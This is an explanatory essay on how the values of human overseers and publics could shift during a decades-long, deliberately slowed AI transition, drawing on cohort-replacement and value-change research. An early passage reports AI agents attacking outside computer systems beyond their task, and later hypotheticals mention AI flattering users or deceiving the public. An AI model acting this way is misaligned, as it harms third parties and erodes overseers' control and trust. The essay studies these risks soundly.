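# How the Values of Human Overseers Would Change During a Deliberately Slow AI Transition

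## What a slow AI transition is and why its overseers would change

A prolonged AI transition is a move to superhuman AI that governments or companies deliberately slow, by agreement or by law, so that it takes a decade or more. Superhuman AI means systems that do better than people at essentially every mental task; the most capable of these are usually called artificial superintelligence. The main argument for going slowly is safety, because researchers need time to learn how to make such systems reliably do what people want. But by the time they finish that research, the people overseeing the slowdown may have retired, lost elections, changed their minds or died. Their successors, who may have different ideas of what is right, would then decide when to end the slowdown and what the superhuman AI should be used for.

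### The reasons for delay, and the people in charge of it

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, rests the basic case for restraint on the premise that safety work takes time. If people don't have enough time at one stage of development to make the next stage safe, the next stage may kill or disempower them. Handing the safety research to AI systems would speed it up, and Carlsmith puts a good deal of hope in that, but those systems would need time too.

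*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives reasons to think a slow transition could take a long time. A training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a modern AI system behaves. Nobody can adjust these weights by hand to give the system a particular goal, or say with any certainty why it made a given choice. The team, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than societies accept from technologies such as nuclear power.

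Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now thinks the extra time from a slower transition would be well spent. An old objection is that nobody would know what to do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he concedes that this was a fair point in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how stronger ones go wrong. He changed his view because AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task.

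The overseers of AI are the people who decide what AI may do and judge whether it behaves well. They are developers, regulators, legislators and, indirectly, voters. In the US, developers still do much of this themselves. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the result as self-regulation. Running a long slowdown would take a much larger staff. The draft treaty appended to Scher and colleagues' (2025) proposal places an Executive Council, initially just the US and China, above a technical body. That body would test models, coordinate inspections and, subject to the council's veto, revise which research is permitted as circumstances change.

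Carlsmith separates two jobs that overseers would have. "Red-lighting" is halting further progress. "Green-lighting" is approving the next step once it looks safe enough, and he expects it to be harder to organise, partly because nations that evaluate each other's systems may have to share secrets. Green-lighting also depends more on the overseers' values, because a test can measure a failure rate, but somebody still has to decide what rate is tolerable and for whose benefit anyone should run the risk.

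The overseers measure an AI system against its alignment target, meaning the values or instructions they want it to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are early examples, which both companies have since revised. The overseers' values shape both the target and their judgment of whether a system meets it. If those values change during a thirty-year wait, the target and the judgment may both change, quite possibly in the same direction, which would make the change hard to notice.

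### How long the proposals would last

Most proposals in 2026 would delay AI development by months, or by a year or two. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement asked no company to slow down yet, and that a policy specialist who had talked to many signatories said they didn't want a pause. Amodei's September essay went further, but the delay it discussed was still short. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects stopping or pausing altogether as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then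 build powerful AI first.

The concrete measures are even shorter. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that if this started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. In Lifland's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks gains two or three days, though he suspects this estimate is a little low. All these medians are highly uncertain, but no plausible error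 would make the delays longer than a single presidential term.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He and five co-authors wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its Plan A starts with a deal between the US and China in 2029, and the world stops training new models for a while. Training then resumes under rules that open all AI research to inspection, except the weights of finished models, so that dozens of companies advance slowly in view of one another. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The announcement of *AI 2040* puts its arrival without the deal at 2030, so the delay is about ten years. Thomas Larsen, one of the co-authors, described it as "maybe a decade or so" in an interview for Axios' *First look*. The group recommends this plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

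Only a few proposals would last decades. *A Narrow Path* sets out laws and institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, if governments execute them correctly. The MIRI team envisions a halt lasting "potentially decades". Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and that limit, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, and outlaw research that makes general AI more capable. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave with twelve months' notice. A conference reviews the treaty every three years, and amendments need the consensus of the Executive Council.

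The MIRI proposal would lift its restraint when an exit condition is met, rather than on a set date. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, but suggest requiring a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. A public statement of October 2025, which the team cites as a starting point, had a simpler test, requiring a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

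Generational change matters only for restraints that last for decades, whether or not that was planned. If the whole slowdown takes two years, the people who end it will mostly be the people who began it, and their values will have had little time to change. But a restraint could last much longer than planned if it has an exit condition, because it continues until somebody can show that the condition holds. MIRI researchers already suspect that five years might not be enough. If alignment turns out to be harder than people hoped, a ten-year plan could become a twenty-five-year one without anybody choosing that length.

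A slow transition could also collapse early. The AI Futures Project worries about this most in the case of a full halt, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that even a well-implemented halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and notes that the START treaties on nuclear arms fell apart after thirty years. Better algorithms would also make limits on computing harder to enforce. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, they cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Over ten years that is a factor of about 59,000, and by then inspecting large data centres would catch very little. This is the reason for the ban on research, which Carlsmith thinks is much harder to enforce than limits on chips. A thirty-year restraint should therefore not be treated as the expected outcome. But any plan meant to last for decades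 still has to account for a new generation of overseers, because they will be in charge if it succeeds.

### What counts as a change of values

Suppose that in 2030 a regulator refuses to let an AI system decide which patients get a hospital bed, and that in 2045 her office approves it. She may have seen fifteen years of error rates and concluded that the system now makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. In that case her factual beliefs have changed, but she still wants the sickest patients to get the beds. Or perhaps the error rates haven't changed, and she has stopped thinking it wrong for a machine to make that sort of decision. That is value change, a change over time in what people hold to be good, right or permissible. A third possibility is that she retired in 2041 with her opinion unchanged and her successor never thought it wrong.

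These stories look the same in the public record, where each appears as a refusal followed by an approval. Telling a new belief from a new value requires asking a question that holds the facts fixed, such as "Would you still object if the system made no more mistakes than a doctor?" Exit conditions tend to mix questions of belief with questions of value. Whether alignment researchers have a record of solving their problems is mostly a factual question, but how much caution is enough depends largely on values. Public buy-in could come simply because voters had got used to the idea, without any new facts about safety.

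Value drift is value change that nobody decided on, whether the result is better or worse. Endorsed change is value change that the earlier holders would accept if they understood the reasons for it. A change can be both, because drift concerns only how the change came about. For example, the staff of an oversight body might become less willing over twenty years to let AI systems flatter their users, without a vote or even a memo about it. The founders might well approve of this drift. They might also be appalled by a change that isn't drift, such as a formal vote to let AI systems deceive the public in a good cause.

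Endorsement is hard to judge because it depends on what absent people would think after hearing reasons they never heard. Their successors have to answer that question, and they have an obvious interest in concluding that those people would have approved. The idea is still hard to do without, since some people hope for this kind of change. They would like a "long reflection", a long and safe period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible.

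### Who would still be in the room

The regulator who retired is the easiest case to quantify. If a fraction *r* of an oversight body leaves each year and nobody returns, the share of founders remaining after *t* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If 5% leave each year, about 57% of the founders would remain after the eleven years between Plan A's deal and its superintelligence (0.95<sup>11</sup>). They would lose their majority in the fourteenth year, and about 21% would remain after thirty years (0.95<sup>30</sup>).

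| Time since founding | Proposal of roughly that length | Founders left at 5% a year | Founders left at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Top of the estimated delay from a 60–90-day waiting period | 98% | 96% |
| 2 years | "An extra year or two" | 90% | 81% |
| 11 years | Plan A, 2029 to 2040 | 57% | 31% |
| 20 years | A 20-year ban | 36% | 12% |
| 30 years | A halt of three decades | 21% | 4% |

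The 5% rate is illustrative, and holding it constant overstates how many of the original staff would remain after a long restraint. Departures cluster when a new government replaces an agency's leaders, or when people who joined at the same age retire at about the same time. A founder who was 45 at the signing would be 75 thirty years later, so a body that began with mid-career staff could keep most of them for fifteen years and have almost none left after thirty.

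Leaders turn over faster, partly because of legal limits. The US Constitution allows a president two elected terms, so whoever is president when Plan A's deal goes through in 2029 must leave office by January 2037, three years before superintelligence arrives. Xi Jinping faces no such limit, but would turn 87 in 2040. The electorate changes more slowly but eventually just as thoroughly. A child who is seven in 2029 can vote in 2040, and if a restraint lasted thirty years, every voter under 48 would have come of age while it was in force.

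This arithmetic does not show that values would change. If every departing inspector chose a successor with the same values, a body could replace all its members and still judge AI as before. Its values would change only if something made the newcomers different from the people they replaced or changed the people who stayed.

One such route is generational change. Recruits and young voters, who formed their outlook at a different time from the founders, gradually replace them, so the overseers' values can change without anyone changing their mind. An agency's aims can also shift while its founding rules stay formally the same, through the habits it builds up, the people it hires and the interests it has to accommodate. Working with AI could also change overseers' values, even those of founders who never leave their posts. The MIRI halt would leave existing AI applications in use, and Plan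 A would keep adding more capable ones, so overseers under either plan would spend the whole period working with the technology they were supposed to judge.

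## How one generation's values replace another's

Suppose that 40% of a country's adults approve of letting AI systems make life-and-death medical decisions in 2030, and that 58% approve in 2060. Some of the 18-point rise may come from people who changed their minds, which is within-person change. The rest would be cohort replacement: older people who disapproved have died, and younger people who approve have grown up and taken their place. (A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time.)

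During a long restraint on AI, it matters whether values shift because people change their minds or because a new generation replaces the old one. Somebody who changed her mind can explain why, and others can judge whether the reason was good. People who have approved of something since they were eighteen may never have thought about the case against it. Minds can also change within a few years, while replacement has to wait for people to die or retire.

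### Splitting a change in two

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh worked out a simple way to divide up such a rise. It needs a survey that puts the same question to a new sample of people every year or so. An analyst fits a linear regression to the answers, which estimates how much they vary with the year of the survey and, separately, with the respondent's year of birth. The year coefficient measures how far people with the same birth year move per calendar year. The birth-year coefficient measures how much people born a year apart differ in the same survey. Then:

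change in the average ≈ (year coefficient × years elapsed) + (birth-year coefficient × rise in mean birth year)

In the medical example, suppose that approval rises by 0.2 points per survey year among people with the same birth year, and is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. Over 30 years, within-person change contributes 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. If the mean birth year of the adult population rises by 24 years in that time, replacement contributes 0.5 × 24 = 12 points. The total rise is 18 points, two-thirds of it from replacement.

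The mean birth year of adults would rise by only 24 years between 2030 and 2060 because the average adult would be six years older in 2060 than in 2030. Mean birth year equals the survey year minus the mean age, so it would rise by the full 30 years if the mean age stayed the same. Replacement is therefore slower in an ageing society, and with a constant mean age it would have contributed 15 points.

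The 6 points of within-person change are a net figure. If 20% of adults came to approve and 14% stopped approving, the regression would give the same result as if 6% had come to approve and nobody else had changed their mind. Only a panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can distinguish these cases. The method also assumes that change is steady, but it often isn't. For example, *Change in Attitudes about Same-Sex Relationships*, a decomposition of American survey answers from 1973 to 2018, treats the years before 1991 separately because attitudes began to liberalise quickly only after that.

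### Age, events and generation

A trend in people's values may have three causes: ageing, events that affect everyone at the time (period effects), and lasting differences between generations (cohort effects). These are hard to separate because age always equals survey year minus birth year. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that hundreds and perhaps thousands of articles have produced little agreement on what to do about this.

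If ageing has no effect, the coefficients above mean that events add 0.2 points a year and each later birth year adds 0.5. If people instead become 0.3 points less approving with every year of age, events must add 0.5 points a year, since people still move up by 0.2 on balance. The difference between generations also shrinks to 0.2 points per birth year, because 0.3 of the original 0.5 came from one person being a year older than the other. Both accounts fit every survey equally well, so more data would not help to choose between them.

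| | Ageing, per year | Events, per year | Generation, per birth year | 30-year change if events continue | 30-year change if events stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing has no effect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18 points | 12 points |
| Ageing lowers approval | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18 points | 3 points |

Both accounts fit the past, but they lead to different forecasts. If whatever was moving every age group upwards stopped, the first predicts a further rise of 12 points over the next 30 years and the second a rise of 3. This is a problem for anyone planning a halt on new AI models, because the halt would remove one source of events that move every age group. Sudden changes are easier to interpret, since ageing can't explain a jump that happens in every age group in the same year. For steady trends, researchers have to rely on an assumption from outside the data, most commonly that ageing has little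 effect.

### How settled adults' values are

Much of the evidence comes from the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972. In *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, Vaisey and Lizardo (2016) estimated how much of the variation over time in answers to 164 of its questions was associated with people's birth years and how much with the year of the survey. Birth year explained a good deal of this variation for most questions, especially those about values and morality, but less for those about legal and political institutions.

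Views on interracial marriage are an extreme case of change through cohort replacement. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against such marriages, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. In his lecture *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (2023), Vaisey attributed about 85% of the change to cohort replacement, which suggests that few of the law's supporters changed their minds.

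Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked at individuals directly. Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS interviewed three groups of people three times each, about two years apart. If someone gives a new answer at the second interview because she has changed her mind, she will probably repeat it at the third. If she was only wavering around a fixed opinion, she is about as likely to return to her old answer as to repeat the new one. So the second interview should predict the third better than the first does if changes last, and the first two should predict it equally well if people merely waver.

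Kiley and Vaisey illustrate this with a question on whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had only been wavering, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The evidence for lasting change is therefore the difference of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. Of 183 questions and scales, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, most showed it in less than 1% of people, and none showed it in more than 5%. On a few subjects, including general political outlook and whether most people can be trusted, the signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

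Even if less than 1% of people change every two years, they could add up to almost 15% of the population over the fifteen two-year periods in a thirty-year restraint, provided that different people change each time and all move in the same direction. Kiley and Vaisey's method could also miss value drift. Drift might move everybody the same way by the same amount, in which case their model would absorb the shift into its constant term and find no updating.

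A later test partly answers this worry. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed each question in each group separately, which gave 536 cases. Models with settled opinions fitted best in 71% of cases and models with lasting updates in 16%, while the rest were unclear. A stricter model that also allowed no movement in the average still fitted acceptably in 83% of cases. This suggests there was little hidden common drift, at least over four years.

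Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and concluded that adults keep changing in lasting ways throughout life. The changes are small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. Even if everyone moved in the same direction, thirty years at that rate would add up to 0.21 standard deviations. If the public was evenly split on a question at the start and the underlying views follow a bell curve, that shift would raise support from 50% to about 58%.

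Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that these findings conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Kiley and Vaisey's 2020 study, like Lersch's, mainly sorted questions by whether they showed any lasting change, not by how much. Both studies found lasting change on most questions, but the amount was small. Edelmann and colleagues analyzed 609 questions from the same five countries. After setting aside random fluctuation, they estimated how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the study rather than from differences that existed when it began. The median across questions was about 9%, and the maximum was 26%. The questions with the most change tended to be about things that had themselves changed, such as the government of the day or the respondent's finances. Questions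 on religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties showed very little change.

Even when adults' values are settled, replacement will change little if the young resemble the old. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 from 2008 to 2019 and found few differences between cohorts. Replacement changes the average only on questions where generations disagree, and the American studies probably overrepresent these questions because researchers are drawn to opinions that have changed.

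### Same-sex marriage: when people do change their minds

In 1988, 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry. By 2016, 59.2% did, according to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*. That is an average rise of 1.7 percentage points a year.

Replacement alone could hardly have produced the 47.6-point rise. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly one adult in 60 is replaced each year, or 47% of adults in 28 years. Without anyone changing their mind, essentially every adult who died would have had to be an opponent and every new adult a supporter. The sociologist Dawn Baunach decomposed the change between 1988 and 2010 and attributed only about a third to cohort replacement. If the same proportion held until 2016, replacement accounts for about 16 points and people changing their minds for about 32.

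In the panel data, Kiley and Vaisey also found evidence of lasting change in individuals, and not just the young, on all six GSS questions about gay rights that they examined. American opinion on legalising marijuana shifted a great deal in those years too, but there they found only weak updating, and they think cohort replacement caused most of the change. A poll showing only that support rose on both issues would not reveal this difference.

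Their explanation is that gay rights had an unusual amount of public attention while political leaders were visibly changing sides. During the study, Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favour of same-sex marriage. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from one case. Lee and Mutz (2018) observed that scholars knew a lot about which kinds of people supported same-sex marriage but had little evidence about what had changed anyone's mind.

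If attention is the main condition for rapid change, opinions about AI are likely to behave more like opinions about same-sex marriage than like those about marijuana. AI would be hard to ignore during a prolonged transition, and politicians would argue about it constantly. Kiley and Vaisey add that attention is limited, so only a few beliefs can change this quickly at a time. Within ten years, a public could therefore revise its views on what machines should be allowed to decide, while its views on religion, family or punishment continued to change only as fast as younger generations replaced older ones.

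### How values pass to children

Cohort replacement also requires an explanation of why the young differ from the old. Parents pass on many of their values, but children also pick up others from teachers, friends and strangers. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2001) built a widely used model of how these influences combine.

The lecture notes *Cultural Transmission* set out the simplest version. Everyone has one of two traits, *a* or *b*, and each parent has one child. A parent with trait *a* passes it on directly with probability *τ<sub>a</sub>*, and a parent with trait *b* does so with probability *τ<sub>b</sub>*. If this fails, the child copies an adult chosen at random. When a share *q* of adults have trait *a*, a child of an *a* parent ends up with *a* with probability *τ<sub>a</sub>* + (1 − *τ<sub>a</sub>*)*q*, and a child of a *b* parent with probability (1 − *τ<sub>b</sub>*)*q*.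 Weighting these by the number of parents of each kind gives the change in one generation:

Δ*q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*τ<sub>a</sub>* − *τ<sub>b</sub>*)

Copying strangers does not change the balance by itself, since strangers have the two traits in proportion to their numbers. Instead, *q* changes when parents in one group are more successful than parents in the other at passing their trait to their children. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) makes this change slow when either trait is rare and fastest when the population is evenly split.

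Suppose that 20% of adults have trait *a*, and that *a* parents succeed in passing on their trait 60% of the time and *b* parents 40%. In the first generation, the share with *a* rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, to 23.2%. It passes 50% only in the eighth generation, after more than two centuries, and eventually approaches 100%.

In reality minorities often persist, and the lecture notes mention Basques and Catalans in Spain and ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York. Bisin and Verdier explain this by letting parents choose how hard to try. Parents in a large majority can relax, because their children will probably pick up the same trait from society anyway, while parents in a small minority have to do the work themselves. When family and society can substitute for each other in this way, both traits survive. As an illustration, let *τ<sub>a</sub>* be 0.8 times the share of adults with trait *b*,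 and let *τ<sub>b</sub>* be 0.4 times the share with trait *a*:

| Generation | Share with trait *a*, fixed success rates | Share with trait *a*, parents who adjust their effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 29% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 46% |
| 8 | 54% | 63% |
| Long run | 100% | 67% |

When parents adjust, the trait rises faster at first but stops at two-thirds, where both groups succeed equally often. Real societies have more than two traits, and children don't choose their role models at random. Still, the calculation suggests that differences in upbringing change values slowly compared with the length of a restraint. Thirty years is about one generation, over which the average moves by 3 to 9 points in these examples. Larger shifts between parents and children require something that reaches most young people at once, such as schools, media or a new technology.

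### Family size and population

The model gives every parent one child. If people with one set of values have more children than others, those values can spread even when nobody is especially good at passing them on.

*Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (Vogl and Freese, 2020) measured this effect in the US, using General Social Survey answers from 12,017 adults over 25 between 2004 and 2018. People from larger families were more conservative on family questions. Each additional sibling was associated with a 2.6-point increase in opposition to allowing abortion for any reason a woman chooses, and a 2.3-point increase in opposition to same-sex marriage.

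They then weighted each respondent by one divided by the number of children in the family he or she grew up in, so that a family with five children counted no more than a family with one. With these weights, opposition to abortion was 53% instead of the actual 57%, and opposition to same-sex marriage was 38% instead of 41%. By 2018, differences in fertility had added 7.9 million opponents of same-sex marriage, bringing the total to 54.8 million, 17% more than there would otherwise have been.

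But over the same years opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25%, a drop of 33 points, even though fertility added around 3. Growing up with many siblings also doesn't seem to make people conservative. Most of the association disappeared once Vogl and Freese took religion and education into account, since religious and less educated parents tend to have more children. The 3-point estimate also assumes that the children's views would have stayed the same if all families had been equally large, which may not be true.

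*Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape*, a report in PsyPost, says that people on the right also had more children and grandchildren in most of the European countries in a survey of older adults. In the American data, the effect is specific to questions about the family. Opinions on taxes, immigration and guns had weaker links with family size, some of them in the opposite direction. These findings give no particular reason to expect large families to shift opinion on AI, except on questions that touch on religion or family life, such as AI companions for children.

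Birth rates differ between regions as well as between families. Vogl and Freese mention that differential fertility is a main cause of change in the global shares of the major religions. Averages in multi-country surveys, such as the World Values Survey, can therefore change even if no country's average does. Suppose that a fast-growing region goes from 20% to 25% of humanity over thirty years, and that 70% of its people approve of something that 40% approve of elsewhere. World approval rises by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points. This effect is as large as an ordinary difference between generations only if regional growth is very uneven or regions disagree very strongly.

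### A small body of overseers

These figures describe whole populations, but the developers and regulators who would oversee a slow transition are a small, highly educated group. Each process would work differently among them.

In the decomposition, the effect of cohort replacement depends on the mean birth year, which equals the current year minus the mean age for both an agency and a country. If an agency's mean age stays constant, its mean birth year rises by one year per year whatever its turnover, because with higher turnover each recruit is closer in age to the person he or she replaces. Cohort replacement is therefore not necessarily faster in an agency that loses 5% of its staff a year than in a public that loses fewer than 2% of its adults.

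The timing could still be different. Suppose that the founders are 45 on average and nearly all stay for fifteen years. The mean birth year stays the same, so replacement contributes nothing while the public keeps changing. If recruits then bring the mean age back down from 60 to 45 over the next fifteen years, the mean birth year rises by 30. At 0.5 points per birth year, that produces a 15-point shift, all in the second half of the restraint. The agency would fall behind public opinion for years and then catch up quickly, perhaps just as it was deciding whether to lift the restraint.

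Overseers who stay may also be slower than the public to change their minds. Edelmann and colleagues found that within-person change was less important among Americans with a college degree than among those without one for more than 80% of the 183 GSS items. Most of the differences were small, but for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, the figure for within-person change was almost four times as high among non-graduates. Specialists in a creative profession show some of the same stability. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood et al., 2022) examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 to see whether an author's birth year or a book's publication date better explained how writing changed. Birth year was the better explanation for 54.7% of the variation that time could explain, though novelists did also change over their careers.

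This stability may not extend to overseers' views on AI. They would think about AI every working day, and if Kiley and Vaisey are right about gay rights, people revise their views on matters that get that much attention. The safest guess is that long-serving overseers would keep their general moral outlook but change their minds about AI.

Family size and regional population growth would affect overseers' values mostly through voters. Staff with advanced degrees come disproportionately from small families. In the GSS sample, Americans with postgraduate degrees had 2.5 siblings on average, compared with 5.8 for those who hadn't finished high school. Regional growth would change who the overseers are only if seats were allocated by population, and the Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty would begin with just the US and China.

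Recruitment probably matters more than any of this. Senior staff in an agency choose and train their successors, so their role is roughly that of parents in Bisin and Verdier's model, except that they also choose whom they train. A generation of staff might last ten years instead of thirty. In that case, even if nobody selected recruits for their opinions, the fixed success rates used above would raise a faction's share of posts from 20% to 31% after thirty years. The same advantage in family upbringing would raise it to 23%.

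Selection could be much faster, because social groups often differ more than generations do. Vogl and Freese found that opposition to abortion was 40 points lower among Americans with graduate degrees than among those who hadn't finished high school, and opposition to same-sex marriage was 31 points lower. In the medical example, thirty years of cohort replacement moved the public by 12 points. No agency will change its staff's education levels that much, but professions and political parties can also differ widely on questions of risk and authority. A director who began hiring engineers instead of lawyers, or one party's supporters instead of the other's, might change an agency's values more in five years than cohort replacement would change the public's in thirty.

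## How far values have moved in a few decades, and in which direction

The numbers in the medical example were made up, but real values have changed as much over similar periods. In 1981, 44% of people in Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany thought homosexuality was never justifiable. By 2006, 21% did. Other values hardly changed over those decades, and a few moved back. Anyone planning a thirty-year restraint on AI would want to know in advance which values will change, and in which direction.

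### From security to self-expression

In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that rich countries were moving from "materialist" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "post-materialist" ones, which put autonomy and self-expression first. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart 2008) bases this on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people care most about whatever they urgently need, so those who take survival for granted give more weight to other things. The socialisation hypothesis is that people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. Together they imply that an economic boom starts to affect the electorate's values fifteen or twenty years later, when the children who grew up in it begin to vote.

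Ronald Inglehart's surveys asked people to choose between "materialist" goals, such as fighting rising prices, and "post-materialist" goals, such as protecting free speech. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. If the young kept their values as they aged, there would be about as many post-materialists as materialists within four decades.

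In the Western European countries Inglehart studied, materialists were four times as numerous as post-materialists in the early 1970s, but slightly outnumbered by 2006. In the US, materialists went from outnumbering post-materialists three to one to being outnumbered two to one. Generations kept their values as they aged, and none became more materialist over the 35 years. Inglehart had published his prediction of this shift in 1971, making it one of the few successful forecasts of value change over a period as long as a prolonged transition.

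The measure has weaknesses. Respondents rank the goals, so their answers show which goal they put first but not how much they care about each. One goal is fighting rising prices, and Inglehart found that all generations moved towards materialism when inflation was high and moved back when it fell. Someone who chooses that goal in a bad year may be reacting to current prices rather than expressing a lasting value. The short version of the question has no goal about jobs, so a public worried about unemployment could look more post-materialist than it is. These problems matter less for a 35-year series, in which good and bad years roughly cancel out, than for a comparison of two surveys.

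The trend also stopped with people born after 1965, who were slightly less post-materialist than those born in the two decades before them. Inglehart attributed this to stagnant incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. By 2006 the gap between the oldest and youngest generations was less than half its 1970 size. He expected the shift to end once the pre-war generations had died, unless people began to feel more secure again.

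Inglehart, replying to a critic in *After Postmaterialism*, pointed out that he had always made the shift conditional on rising security. That is fair, but it means that forecasting values requires forecasting how secure today's children will feel. This is very hard to know for a slow AI transition. AI might make the next generation rich or take their parents' jobs, and on Inglehart's theory these outcomes would push the values of voters in 2060 in opposite directions.

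### Countries moving apart

A treaty-based restraint would depend on the publics of several countries, whose values have not all moved together. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used seven rounds of the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, to compare answers to 40 questions about values across 76 countries. It put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the national averages were spread in each round. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

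Averaged over all the questions, the standard deviation between countries rose by only 0.004 per round, or about 0.024 over the whole period. But the spread grew a lot on questions about tolerance and obedience, increasing by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Most of this increase happened in the first five rounds, after which the spread levelled off.

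Australia and Pakistan, for example, have moved apart in their values. When the survey first reached them, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Australia's average on divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1, while Pakistan's rose only from 0.10 to 0.15. Continents show a pattern similar to the one on divorce. On the most divergent questions, the averages for Europe, Oceania and the Americas rose, while those for Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

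Different countries took part in different rounds, which could have produced a false divergence. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that had data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found that their values had diverged too. They also found that countries in the same region had become more alike. Two governments on different continents might therefore sign a treaty when their publics broadly agree and have to renew it when they no longer do, even if nobody has acted in bad faith.

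### Fast, slow and backwards

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of how fast values have changed. It combines the World Values Survey with two similar projects to estimate how opinion changed on 33 moral questions across 94 societies. It measures change in log odds, where the odds are the number of people who hold an opinion divided by the number who don't. Acceptance of homosexuality rose by 0.64 per decade, so the odds almost doubled every ten years. The last column of the table below shows how much support an opinion that started at 50% would have after changing at each rate.

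| Opinion | Change in log odds per decade | Support after 30 years, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | +0.64 | 87% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | +0.53 | 83% |
| Divorce can be justified | +0.36 | 75% |
| Abortion can be justified | +0.24 | 67% |
| People should be free to organise protest marches | +0.14 | 60% |
| Killing in self-defence can be justified | 0.00 | 50% |
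| Employees should follow instructions they disagree with | 0.00 | 50% |
| Lying can be justified | −0.07 | 45% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | −0.24 | 33% |
| Adultery can be justified | −0.25 | 32% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.38 | 24% |

The fastest changes were in attitudes to sex, drugs, marriage and the roles of men and women. Across 60 countries, willingness to obey a boss one disagrees with did not change over time. This is more surprising, because Inglehart thought that deference to every kind of authority was declining. The question about obeying a boss is one of the few on the list that bear directly on how an oversight agency works.

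Support for immigrants' rights and tolerance of adultery both fell, although the other changes were generally in a liberal direction. The fall for adultery is less certain, because a separate series on whether extramarital sex is wrong showed almost no change. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* reports a more recent reversal between surveys in 2018 and 2022. Self-direction and concern for the environment ranked low but not last in the first survey, and were the least preferred values in the second. The pandemic began between the two surveys, so this shift may not last.

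Some national trends also differ from the global averages. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues observed that US opinion on gay rights moved dramatically while opinion on abortion rights hardly moved.

### Why some opinions gain ground

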